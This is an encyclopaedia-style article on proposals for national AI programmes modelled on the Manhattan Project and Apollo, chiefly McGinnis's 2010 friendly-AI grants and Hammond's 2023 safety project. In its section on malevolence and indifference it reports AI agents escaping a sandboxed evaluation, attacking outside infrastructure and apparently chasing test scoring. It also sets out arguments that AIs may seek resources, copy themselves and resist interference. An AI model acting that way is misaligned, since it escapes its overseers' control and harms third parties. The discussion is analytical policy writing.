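# Proposals for National AI Sprints and Manhattan Projects for AI Safety, and Their Critics

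## The Manhattan Project as a model for AI policy

Since 2010, writers and official bodies have urged governments, nearly always that of the United States, to start and direct a very large programme to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or make it safe. Many have called for a "Manhattan Project", after the American effort that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Others prefer a comparison with the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Both comparisons suggest huge public spending and a short deadline, but they leave most other things open, including the programme's purpose.

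A few terms recur in nearly all of these proposals. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of those tasks. Neither term has a sharp threshold. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the research literature, lists a dozen competing names for advanced AI, and even writers who use the term AGI set different thresholds for it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

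A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it with a long computation that adjusts a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They estimate that Grok 3's training run, the largest they knew of in July 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 19 times as much.

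### How the Manhattan Project worked

The bomb project started slowly. In 1939 scientists who feared that Germany might be building an atomic weapon proposed that the United States speed up its own research, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a Congressional Research Service comparison (Stine 2009). Committees ran the work for the next two years. In 1940 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the new National Defense Research Committee, took over the government's small uranium committee. According to the encyclopaedia article *S 1 Executive Committee*, he appointed no foreign-born scientists to it, for security reasons, and a ban on publishing uranium and fission research took effect at this time. Both restrictions came well before anyone had decided to build a bomb. President Roosevelt gave his secret and still tentative approval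 in January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The project then moved quickly. Roosevelt approved a handover to the Army in June 1942, and Army officer Leslie Groves took charge in September. Final approval to build a bomb came in December 1942, and the first test explosion took place thirty-one months later, in July 1945. The workforce grew from almost nothing in late 1942 to about 125,000 people in 1944.

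Much of that speed came from trying several ways of producing bomb material at once. A bomb needs either uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235, which is scarce in nature, or plutonium, which reactors make out of uranium. Nobody could be sure in 1942 which production method would work on an industrial scale, so the project built plants for several. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, one plant pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, another used magnets to separate beams of charged uranium by weight, and a third used differences in temperature. Reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. People usually use the term "crash programme" for an effort like this, which spends heavily and pursues several routes at once to reach a set goal quickly.

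Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* shows how much the hedging cost. By the end of 1945 the government had spent $512 million on the gaseous diffusion plant, $478 million on the electromagnetic plant, $16 million on thermal diffusion, $390 million on Hanford and $27 million on plants for heavy water, which certain reactors use. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the weapon, took $74 million and other research and development took $70 million, together less than 8 per cent of the $1.89 billion total. Most of the budget went on construction, although the project is famous for its scientists. The comparison with AI holds up rather well here, since Berg and Ho assume that hardware would take about 80 per cent of the spending on an American AI project of comparable scale.

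The project also hedged on the weapon itself by developing both a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* explains that the plutonium bomb depended on implosion, a method so doubtful that officials tested it in the desert on 16 July 1945. Both types of bomb worked, and the United States used the uranium bomb at Hiroshima and the plutonium bomb at Nagasaki.

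The Army directed all this, and private companies did much of it. The chemical firm DuPont designed and built heavy water plants in three states. Other contractors built and ran the closed towns where the workers lived, and by 1945 Oak Ridge alone had about 75,000 inhabitants. Because materials were scarce during the war, the project also needed priority ratings, government rankings that determined whose orders suppliers filled first. The Manhattan District's *General Priorities Program* (1947), a volume of the project's official history, attributes the pace of the work largely to these ratings.

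Congress knew very little about the project. The Secretary of War discouraged members from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944, more than a year into the project, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for it, though by Groves's own account they still did not know its purpose. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Stine puts the eventual cost at $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946, fifteen times as much over a somewhat longer period. If the programme had been open, its leaders would have had to defend that overrun every year.

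### Apollo on the same points

Apollo was also a response to a rival, but one whose lead was public. Congress decided to fund it in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space. NASA, a civilian agency, ran the programme and publicly announced its aim of landing Americans on the Moon and returning them safely to Earth. Like Groves, NASA relied on outside organisations, and its historical data book calls the role of industrial and academic contractors "key" (NASA, 2023). NASA compared several ways of getting to the lunar surface and chose one in 1962, rather than building rival systems side by side as Groves had.

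NASA also had to argue for Apollo's money in public. By 1966, three years before the first landing, Apollo had lost much of the enthusiasm of 1961, partly because many Americans thought the race was already won, according to the NASA history *Chariots for Apollo*. NASA asked for $5.58 billion for fiscal year 1967. President Johnson cut the request to $5.012 billion, and Congress cut it to $4.968 billion. The cuts barely touched Apollo and fell instead on the programme meant to follow it. A public project with a popular goal can evidently survive this kind of scrutiny, at least for a few years.

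Estimates of Apollo's cost depend on what they include. Stine uses a NASA figure of $19.4 billion for the fiscal years 1960 to 1973. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion for the same period, including $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overheads. NASA as a whole spent $49.4 billion in those years.

### The two programmes as a share of the economy

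Writers on AI usually translate these sums into a share of gross domestic product (GDP), so as to say what an equal effort would cost now. Their shares disagree. Berg and Ho give 0.4 per cent of GDP for the Manhattan Project at its peak and 0.8 per cent for NASA at the peak of Apollo, which they convert to $122 billion and $244 billion a year in today's economy. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, give about 0.4 per cent "annually" for both programmes, or $100 billion. (Matt Chessen is a policy fellow at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer.)

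The two percentages differ because Berg and Ho's 0.8 per cent covers all of NASA's spending, as they say, while the 0.4 per cent covers only the Moon programme. NASA spent $5.933 billion in fiscal year 1966, according to the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. That year ran from July 1965 to June 1966, under the old calendar that the White House's *Historical Tables* (2020) describe. GDP for the same year was $757.2 billion, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Historical Tables*, so NASA's spending was 0.78 per cent of GDP. Apollo received $3.0 billion that year, by Stine's account, or 0.40 per cent of GDP.

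Chessen and Martell are wrong to say "annually". Both programmes reached 0.4 per cent of GDP only in their most expensive year. Each programme's total cost was about 0.2 per cent of total GDP over the years it lasted.

| What the figure counts | Spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | about $0.8–0.9 billion (implied by the share) | 0.4% |
| Manhattan Project, average of 1942–46 | $0.44 billion a year | 0.2% |
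| Apollo alone, fiscal year 1966 | $3.0 billion | 0.4% |
| All of NASA, fiscal year 1966 | $5.9 billion | 0.8% |
| Apollo alone, average of fiscal years 1960–73 | $1.4 billion a year | 0.2% |

Stine dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946 and Brookings dates it to 1944. The earlier date looks more likely, because $1.89 billion of the $2.2 billion had been spent by the end of 1945. The choice of year makes little difference to the share, since GDP grew only from $209.0 billion in 1944 to $222.9 billion in 1946. For NASA, one could also count budget authority, which is permission to commit money rather than money paid out. The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* gives that as $5,175 million for 1966, or about 0.7 per cent of GDP.

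The method used to convert Apollo's cost to present-day terms matters far more than any of this. In *Project Apollo 1960*, a spreadsheet of the programme's costs, Dreier calculates that Apollo's $25.8 billion is equivalent to $298 billion after adjustment for inflation. A programme in 2020 would have had to cost $655 billion to take up the same share of the economy as Apollo did. A claim that an AI project would cost "as much as Apollo" could refer to either sum.

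### What the comparison leaves open

Americans cited the Manhattan Project as a model long before AI became a policy issue. The foreword to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), the Department of Energy's official history, calls the bomb project the "organizational model" for the large American research programmes of the later twentieth century. In 2009 the House of Representatives rejected a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" by 256 to 172.

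Stine's comparison, written for that energy debate, suggests that money alone does not explain the success of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The federal government spent about $118 billion on energy technology research between 1974 and 2008, in 2008 dollars. That is more than the $22 billion spent on the Manhattan Project or the $98 billion spent on Apollo, yet observers have generally judged the energy programmes of the 1970s less successful than either. Stine points to two differences. The bomb and the Moon landing were single, concrete goals, while energy research had to serve security of supply, commercial viability and the environment together. The government was also the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, whereas energy technology had to sell on a market.

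By those two tests, AI looks more like energy than like the bomb. People disagree about what would count as AGI, and most of the customers for AI are private. Chessen and Martell similarly describe AGI as a general-purpose technology, not a "wonder weapon". But a government could set a narrower target, such as a training run of a given size, which is closer to Berg and Ho's approach. They define an AI Manhattan Project as one that the US government initiates, that pools the computing resources of private companies, and whose spending on compute reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. They deliberately leave open how secret it would be and how much it would rely on the private sector.

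Since the name settles so little, it helps to put the same five questions to every proposal.

Writers have used "Manhattan Project" for both AI safety and AI capability programmes, so readers can't tell from the label alone which is meant. In 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, a government effort to learn how to keep powerful AI systems under control. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence capability". A supporter of either proposal might well oppose the other.

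The US government owned the bombs that the Manhattan Project made. An AI project would produce model weights, and private companies own the weights of the leading American models. The government could take ownership of those weights, build its own models, or leave ownership with the companies and buy what it needs.

The Manhattan Project hired companies under contract, and its priority ratings obliged suppliers to serve it ahead of other customers. Berg and Ho note that the project held the AAA rating, and they see a modern equivalent in the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president put government orders first. The government invoked the act more than a hundred times during the Covid pandemic, so using it for AI data centres or power plants would not require a war.

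Chessen and Martell treat secrecy as the main contrast between the two precedents, and they expect a secret military AGI programme to add to public distrust of AI. A government could guard the model weights but publish the research, classify the research as well, or hide the programme's existence, as Roosevelt did. It is hard to imagine a government hiding a project that would need several gigawatts of electricity.

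A government planning a Manhattan Project for AI would have to decide whom to exclude. Vannevar Bush kept foreign-born scientists off his uranium committee, and the War Department kept out nearly all of Congress. The United States also kept the bomb from the Soviet Union, then its ally, and post-war plans to put atomic energy under international control failed. The AI proposals usually exclude China, but a government would also have to decide whether to exclude its allies, university researchers, and any American company that did not join.

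## McGinnis's 2010 case for public funding of friendly AI

John McGinnis (2010), who teaches constitutional law at Northwestern University, made one of the earliest arguments for a government programme to make advanced AI safe. In *Accelerating AI*, an essay that Northwestern's law review published online that April, he asked the United States to fund research into "friendly AI" instead of banning or heavily regulating the technology. His programme would have been tiny compared with the Manhattan Project. He proposed small research grants that the government would expand if they worked, and he named no budget.

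McGinnis took the term "friendly AI" from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that hoped to build such a system itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the institute's researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) set a high standard for friendliness, summing it up partly as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". McGinnis's standard is lower, requiring only that an AI not decide of its own accord to harm humans, and he leaves the engineering to others.

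### Strong AI by 2030

McGinnis first tries to persuade lawyers that "strong AI" is worth their time. He uses the term for machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving, which is close to what later writers call AGI. He expects such machines to overtake people soon after they appear, because the methods that produced them could keep improving them. He thinks that whether anyone can build them depends on three premises.

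The first premise is functionalism, the view that thinking does not depend on what the thinker is made of, so a computer could think, as a brain does. The philosopher John Searle had objected with a story about a person in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding any Chinese. McGinnis prefers the reply that the person and the instructions, taken as one system, do understand Chinese.

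McGinnis based his second premise, that computers will have enough power, on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. He wrote that if this continued, a computer's hardware would probably match a human brain between 2025 and 2030, and that it was hard to believe this would happen later than the middle of the century.

McGinnis's third premise concerns software, where he admits "daunting challenges". He answers some critics who thought AI had little to show for fifty years of work by pointing out that a computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 and that computer-driven cars could already navigate city traffic. He claims only that strong AI is "quite plausible", which is enough for his argument because he expects weaker AI to be useful too.

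The software premise has done better than the sceptics of 2010 expected. The hardware forecast is harder to judge because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. A high-end graphics card performs roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, and estimates for the brain run from below that figure to far above it, so on some of them McGinnis was too cautious. But the forecast was about how fast a machine runs, and the great expense of modern AI is in training. Berg and Ho estimate that training Grok 3 took about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a middling guess for the brain, that much arithmetic would take nearly 13,000 years. A computer could therefore match a brain in speed and still be far too slow to train a frontier model.

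### Joy's call to give up AI, and the garage

McGinnis's main opponent is Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant abandoning the technologies that lead to such dangers, including strong AI.

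Kurzweil (2000) answered within months in *Promise and Peril*. He thought the developments inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of the word "we", writing that if "we" could decide not to develop AI, "we" could more easily end world hunger. He wanted to see the whole world give up nuclear weapons first, as a test case, since they have few or no civilian uses.

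McGinnis argues that relinquishing AI would require legal prohibitions, and he asks who would enact and obey them. Countries are unlikely to ban AI on their own because their armed forces depend so much on computing. If the United States did give up AI, he argues, "rogue nations" would have more reason to develop it, and the world would lose the country that does most to keep the peace. A global agreement would also be difficult. Iran and North Korea had already shown how hard it is to persuade governments not to pursue nuclear weapons, and McGinnis expects AI to be harder still because there are many more ways to develop strong AI than to build a bomb. A bomb also needs a large industrial plant, whereas "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage." Colleges were doing such research at the time, and he suspects that it might not need even a college's resources.

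Joy had also suggested that scientists take a kind of Hippocratic oath against dangerous AI research. McGinnis expects many to refuse because they don't share Joy's forecasts, and expects governments to stop others from keeping the oath. Industry would tempt the rest with money. Even willing scientists would struggle to keep it, because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI.

Most of McGinnis's case does not depend on the idea that AI could be built in a garage, but his claim that a ban would be unenforceable depends heavily on it, as does his claim that a country could hardly enforce one on its own residents. The idea is now plainly wrong for frontier AI. If a data-centre chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, both reasonable round figures, then training Grok 3 would have taken about 280 million chip-hours, or nearly 130,000 chips running for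 three months, at a rental cost of roughly $560 million. A hobbyist with one good graphics card would need more than 100,000 years. Given how fast training compute had been growing, the largest runs of 2026 have very probably cost more than Grok 3's.

Some writers doubted the premise long before these sums were known. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals, cites McGinnis among those who think AGI would be easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. It replies that cutting-edge research usually needs major investment, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. It also reports the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that progress in computing depends on a few very expensive chip factories, which are easy to regulate. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) goes further, arguing that a government project might monopolise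 the computing resources needed for frontier training and so in effect ban everyone else from it, which would be impossible if people could develop the technology in garages.

McGinnis did qualify his claim somewhat by limiting it to "current levels of technology" and by writing about research, which includes more than training the largest models. People with little money can still test new training methods or modify a model with published weights. Yudkowsky's version of the premise has aged better because he put the stages in order. He wrote that as computing gets cheaper, AI comes within reach of nations that ignore a ban, then of factions, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement". On this view, a ban on frontier training could work for some years and then fail as the cost of any given capability falls.

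So McGinnis's example of AI research in a garage no longer shows that a state couldn't stop dangerous research within its own borders, at least for the most capable systems. His case against a ban now has to rest mostly on rivalry between states. Data centres are easier to find than garages, but that alone would not make an international agreement verifiable.

### Malevolence and indifference

McGinnis thinks that people exaggerate the danger of AI because they imagine machines as people. Humans put their own welfare first because evolution favoured ancestors who did. Machines did not evolve this way, so he sees no reason to assume that they will want to escape control or take power.

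McGinnis allows for exceptions. Developers might breed AI systems through a tournament in which versions advance by defeating one another, which could produce something more dangerous. A "will to power" might also emerge unplanned from some line of research. But he thinks the greatest problem is an AI that is indifferent to human welfare and harms people while solving some other problem. He writes that indifference is "much more easily cured" than innate malevolence, because developers can program an AI to weigh human values in its decisions. He says the key "will be to assure such programming."

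Sotala and Yampolskiy agree that a machine need not be hostile to be dangerous, but they think indifference is much harder to correct than McGinnis does. One reason is that nobody can say precisely what the machine should value. In their example, an AI that maximises the satisfaction of human preferences might alter people's brains to give them desires that are easy to satisfy. They also describe an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that extra resources and continued existence are useful for almost any goal. A machine could therefore seek resources, copy itself and resist interference without any inherited drive for power.

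The Omohundro and Bostrom argument undercuts what seems to be McGinnis's strongest point. He is right that evolution explains the human appetite for power, but it may not be the only source of such behaviour. If the argument is sound, an indifferent machine with a long-term goal might act much like a malevolent one.

Events in 2026 provide some evidence. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute have announced serious failures to contain AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some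 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

That looks far more like indifference than malice, which fits McGinnis's diagnosis but counts against his cure. OpenAI had plenty of money and strong commercial reasons to prevent such an attack, and it still failed. Developers of frontier models can't write human values into a program line by line, as McGinnis's wording suggests. They have to instil them through training and then test the model's behaviour, and tests can miss problems. The episode is limited evidence, because the agents were in an evaluation of hacking ability and poor isolation was part of the problem. McGinnis was also comparing indifference with malevolence, and nobody has measured how hard it would be to cure a truly malevolent AI. Still, without that comparison, it isn't fair to describe indifference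 in 2026 as "easily cured".

### Grants chosen by peer review

McGinnis concludes that if friendliness is possible but not assured, the government should pay people to work on it. He considers three ways of doing so and rejects two. The government could write detailed requirements for a friendly AI project, but it doesn't know what they should be. It could offer a prize, but prizes work best with a clearly measurable goal, and the government can't define a finished friendly AI well enough to judge who has won. He doubts it could define a useful intermediate goal either.

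McGinnis's preferred model is the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would read competing proposals and choose those designed "both to advance AI and assure" suitable safeguards. The programme should start out "quite modest and inexpensive", and the government could expand it once it had been shown to advance the goals of friendly AI.

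The last condition is awkward because it makes the programme's growth depend on demonstrated progress, while McGinnis rejects prizes on the grounds that nobody can measure progress towards friendly AI. He could answer that expert reviewers often judge whether research is going well without a formal measure, as they do in medicine. That may be good enough for renewing a small grant, but it seems a weak basis for deciding to spend billions.

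In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy contrast McGinnis's grants with proposals for regulation, such as legal scholar Richard Posner's proposed federal board, which could forbid research that creates undue risk. They also mention AI researcher Shane Legg's suggestion that a funding body act like a venture capitalist, backing promising teams and cutting off any that fail to make significant progress. Legg's approach would drop failures faster than McGinnis's, but it requires the same judgement about what counts as progress.

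McGinnis says in a footnote that he and the Singularity Institute both consider relinquishment infeasible, but he reads the institute as wanting the government to stay out, while he thinks public money would give friendly AI the momentum to beat less friendly versions. His reading is fair on regulation, since Yudkowsky expected any rules that Congress enforced to be "completely unworkable" and would rather trust the most capable researchers than a committee of "elderly but distinguished scientists". Yet Yudkowsky also recommended "selective support", which means choosing the technology one prefers and trying to accelerate it, and this is nearly McGinnis's policy except that the money would come from donors instead of taxpayers.

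They disagree mainly about who should choose. Yudkowsky feared that a review board would impose mistaken ideas on every project. This worry applies less to a grant panel, because researchers it rejects can look for money elsewhere. But a large public programme could still pull a young field towards its reviewers' beliefs. Others thought the institute was already too dismissive of government. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called its neglect of the political process a fundamental error.

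McGinnis expects the grants to have two benefits, one of which is a head start. If the AI that the programme produces stays ahead "in calculating power", people could use it to find ways of preventing the dangers that other kinds of AI might pose. He admits that this is not guaranteed. A small grant programme might produce good ideas about safety, but it could not keep a lead in computing power over companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run. To get the head start that McGinnis describes, the government would now have to run something much closer to a Manhattan Project, or persuade the leading companies to adopt what its grantees discovered.

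Sotala and Yampolskiy raise another difficulty that applies to the head start. They discuss Bostrom's broader proposal that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. They see government funding as one way to do this, but point out that nobody knows for certain which kinds of progress to speed up. One could argue that AGI research is dangerous until someone solves the philosophical problems of safe design, or that it should start early, while primitive hardware keeps progress slow and gradual. McGinnis's panels would fund projects that advance AI and its safeguards together, so if the safeguards failed, public money would have helped bring the danger closer.

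The other benefit is that AI could help with decisions about everything else. McGinnis thinks technology is changing faster than governments can follow, and he gives global warming as an example of a risk that almost nobody recognised when the machines that may have caused it first appeared. Nanotechnology and biotechnology could bring similar surprises sooner. AI could sort the growing amount of data, simulate the effects of policies and serve as "a fire alarm" for dangers people would otherwise miss. Better analysis would also calm unfounded fears, he adds, which might otherwise stop useful inventions. He argues that no other technology can help people manage the effects of other technologies in this way.

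This is a good reason to want AI, but a weaker reason for the government to pay for it, because much of the benefit would come from ordinary commercial systems well short of strong AI. McGinnis also makes the argument conditional on AI remaining "beneficent", so it can't help show that AI will be safe.

### Robots on the battlefield

McGinnis saw no conflict between funding friendly AI and building military robots. The American armed forces had 10 Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007, and he predicted that robots might do most of the fighting in wars twenty or twenty-five years later. Many people found this alarming. He thought that it could make war less destructive, and he gave three reasons:

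- Robots are less vulnerable than soldiers to chemical and biological weapons, so those weapons would lose some of their value.
- Armies often use lethal force to protect their own soldiers. With only machines at risk, they could more often use stun guns and other non-lethal weapons.
- Robotic weapons favour technologically advanced countries, above all the United States, which he regards as on the whole the best enforcer of rules that keep the world peaceful. He credits the Predator with killing terrorists without large wars to hold territory, which he thinks would almost certainly harm more bystanders.

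He adds that the laws of war could apply to robots with at least the same force. Robots might eventually distinguish civilians from fighters better than other weapons do, and an army with no soldiers to protect has less excuse for heavy fire.

The second reason can also count against his case, because a government that risks no soldiers may be readier to start a fight. The third will persuade only readers who share his view of American power. The more serious problem for his wider argument, which McGinnis himself notices, is that a military race might push countries to put strong AI into weapons. He answers that computer-driven weapons don't require strong AI, and that the United States would have powerful incentives to restrain any that it did use. He trusts advanced industrial countries to take more care than others, particularly if they are running a friendly AI programme at the same time.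 His argument thus relies on a small civilian grant programme to influence what armed forces build under pressure from rivals, but he does not explain how it would.

### McGinnis's later writing

McGinnis later wrote a book, *Accelerating Democracy*, about how new technologies might change elections and lawmaking. *Technologies of Future Governments and Electorates* (2013), a long review of the book, criticizes parts of it but recommends it as "a great primer".

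He returned to AI policy in 2017, after Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was the "biggest risk we face as a civilization" and called for regulation. In Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, McGinnis says American governments should do the opposite. He repeats his call for friendly AI grants and his hope that friendlier machines would help forestall dangerous ones. He still doubts that the risk is as great as Musk believes.

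By then McGinnis's main concern was China rather than the "rogue nations" of 2010. He feared that the United States would fall behind even without regulation, because modern AI learns from data and China's larger population generates more of it. He also thought China's universities were more focused on the sciences. His best remedy was immigration. After security vetting, the government should give a green card (permanent residence) to anyone with a genuine doctorate and to any student admitted to an American doctoral programme in computer science. He also argued that malevolent AI was more likely to come from less free societies, where researchers would face less criticism for developing it. He offered no evidence for this, and secrecy in a free country could also shield researchers from much of that criticism.

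McGinnis's 2017 essay would be an awkward basis for a state-run AI project. He wants to speed up American research in general, through grants and talented immigrants, and he treats having the government "direct and restrict" AI as much the same as slowing it down. A supporter of a Manhattan Project for AI could cite his fear of China but would have to reject his distrust of government control.

The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has moved much further from its old position. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), writing for its technical governance team, say that the default course of AI development has a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction. They want governments to build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities and to prepare for international agreements, and they consider the risk of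 a US national project racing to build advanced AI unacceptable. McGinnis wanted more from government than the institute did in 2010, but by 2025 the institute was asking for the kind of prohibition that he and Yudkowsky had both dismissed as impossible.

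## Hammond's 2023 Manhattan Project for AI safety

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, wanted the government to compel the leading AI companies to work together and to train larger models than any of them would pay for, whereas McGinnis had wanted it to offer grants. Hammond made the proposal in May 2023 in an essay for Politico and then in a longer post for the foundation, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), which quotes the essay at length.

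OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier, and an open letter signed by well-known AI researchers had called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful. Hammond opposed a pause. He wrote that the Manhattan Project had tried to master the atomic weapon rather than delay it, and he wanted to take the same approach to AI.

Hammond thought the government's normal rulemaking, with its interagency consultations and public comment periods, would take too long given how soon forecasters expected AGI. In 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weak" AGI around 2040. Weak AGI here means a single system that can compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks, a lower bar than the usual one for AGI. By May 2023, they expected it in 2026, with "strong" AGI, which would also match people at robotic tasks, about five years later.

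### What the project would do

Hammond gave the project five functions. It would:

1. bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and stop racing one another;
2. build government-owned data centres under the highest security, with an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks;
3. compel the companies to collaborate on safety and alignment research, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities;
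4. provide testbeds where academics and other outside scientists could study the insides of large models;
5. run a cloud platform on which the government could train models for its own use, which would protect sensitive data and serve as a hedge against corporate power.

The White House had recently invited the companies to a meeting, which Hammond dismissed as "tea and biscuits". He wanted a public-private venture that the companies would have to join. The Department of Energy or another civilian agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would oversee it.

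Some of the data centres would be top secret. Hammond expected most of the others to serve interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, and he called this part of the plan a "jobs program" because the work takes so many people. His example was OpenAI's attempt in 2023 to have GPT-4 explain each of the 307,200 neurons (small computing units) in GPT-2, a much older model. Only about 1,000 neurons received an explanation that accounted for at least 80 per cent of their behaviour, and OpenAI's researchers found most of those neurons uninteresting. The interesting ones tended to have several functions at once. A developer might be able to train a model that was easier to interpret but performed worse, but Hammond saw no company eager to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one.

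This is a good argument for public money, and it doesn't depend on the rest of the plan. A government could pay for interpretability research on existing models without compelling anyone or building anything more powerful. Hammond suggested that independent groups such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center help set the priorities, or even run the programme. He took for granted that alignment research would go faster with more money and staff.

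### Green, orange and red research

The venture's first task would be to sort AI research into three tiers, which Hammond modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories.

| Tier | Research it covers | What a company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low-risk work that uses or extends existing large models, including nearly all commercial products | Nothing new |
| Orange | Medium-risk work, such as models incrementally more powerful than GPT-4 | Disclose its plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model weights closed |
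| Red | High-risk work, including the largest training runs | Work only in secure government data centres under official oversight, and contribute to a shared plan for building and testing the most powerful models |

Hammond compared red research to "gain of function" work, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities to study them. Only the participating companies could do red research, but the disclosure rules would apply to every AI company under American jurisdiction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had endorsed a version of the tiers enforced by an international agency, but Hammond wanted the United States to set up its own rules first.

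He did not say exactly where red would begin, but he suggested training compute as a rough measure, with a threshold that officials might have to lower as training methods became more efficient. Two weeks later he recorded a conversation, Wright's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), whose outline includes a segment titled "Let a thousand GPT-4 (but not GPT-5) plug-ins bloom." The title suggests that red would begin not far above GPT-4.

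If the red tier had started at ten times GPT-4's training compute, xAI would have had to train Grok 3 in a government building, since Berg and Ho estimate that it used about 19 times as much compute as GPT-4. Other companies would have had to do the same with models of that size. If officials only ever lowered the threshold, all frontier training would move into state facilities within a few years, which comes close to nationalising it. Hammond wanted the tiers to stay flexible, so officials could presumably also raise the threshold once they had tested a class of models and found it safe. But an official would be blamed much more for raising the threshold, if something then went wrong, than for leaving it where it was.

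The orange tier also fits awkwardly with the testbeds. Outside scientists can study a model's internals if its developer publishes the weights, but the orange rules would forbid publishing them for any model much better than GPT-4. Researchers would then depend on the government's testbeds for access they could otherwise have had for the price of the hardware.

### Training ahead of the market

Hammond's most unusual proposal was for the government to train models "far more powerful than what is currently economical" for companies, including some that it had reason to think dangerous. He reasoned that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls as chips and methods improve, so companies will be able to afford a model in a few years that only a government can afford today. If the government trains it now, officials can find out what it can do before anyone sells it. They could also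 run tests with no commercial value, such as deliberately training a model to misbehave, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed and which Hammond thought too risky for a private company.

Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in 2023 dollars, enough to pay for at least 120 such training runs. He called the sum "pocket change" for the federal government, about a sixth of what it had lost to unemployment insurance fraud during the Covid pandemic. His figure for the Manhattan Project is, if anything, rather low, since Stine's estimate of $22 billion was in 2008 dollars and inflation since then would bring it to around $30 billion, or 150 runs.

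Dividing $24 billion by the price of GPT-4 overstates how many training runs the government could buy, because the budget would also have to cover secure buildings, guards, researchers' salaries and failed experiments. The government would also learn little about future models from 120 copies of GPT-4. It would need fewer, larger runs for that. At GPT-4's price per FLOP, the whole $24 billion would buy one run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly six times the size of Grok 3's.

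Hammond asked for only "several billion dollars". At the same price, $4 billion spent on a single run would have bought about 20 times GPT-4's training compute, almost exactly what was used for Grok 3, which became available to the public in February 2025. To use that much compute sooner, the government would have had to win the money from Congress, buy the chips, build a secure site and train the model, all after May 2023. Even if it had finished by the autumn of 2024, it would have been ahead by only a few months, and probably with a weaker model, since training methods improved in the meantime. The full $24 billion would have bought a longer but still temporary lead. Companies now invest so much that staying years ahead of them would require a budget far larger than any Hammond discussed.

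### Creating the danger in order to study it

Hammond recognized that a government that trains the world's most powerful models for the sake of safety also brings those models into existence early. A sociologist who proposed a "San Francisco Project" in Salon the same month saw the same problem. The project would be an international scientific effort to build safe AI, more ambitious than the Manhattan Project. Like Hammond, the sociologist thought a pause was politically infeasible, but insisted that the project stay "laser-focused on safety and alignment" so that it would not further advance AI capabilities.

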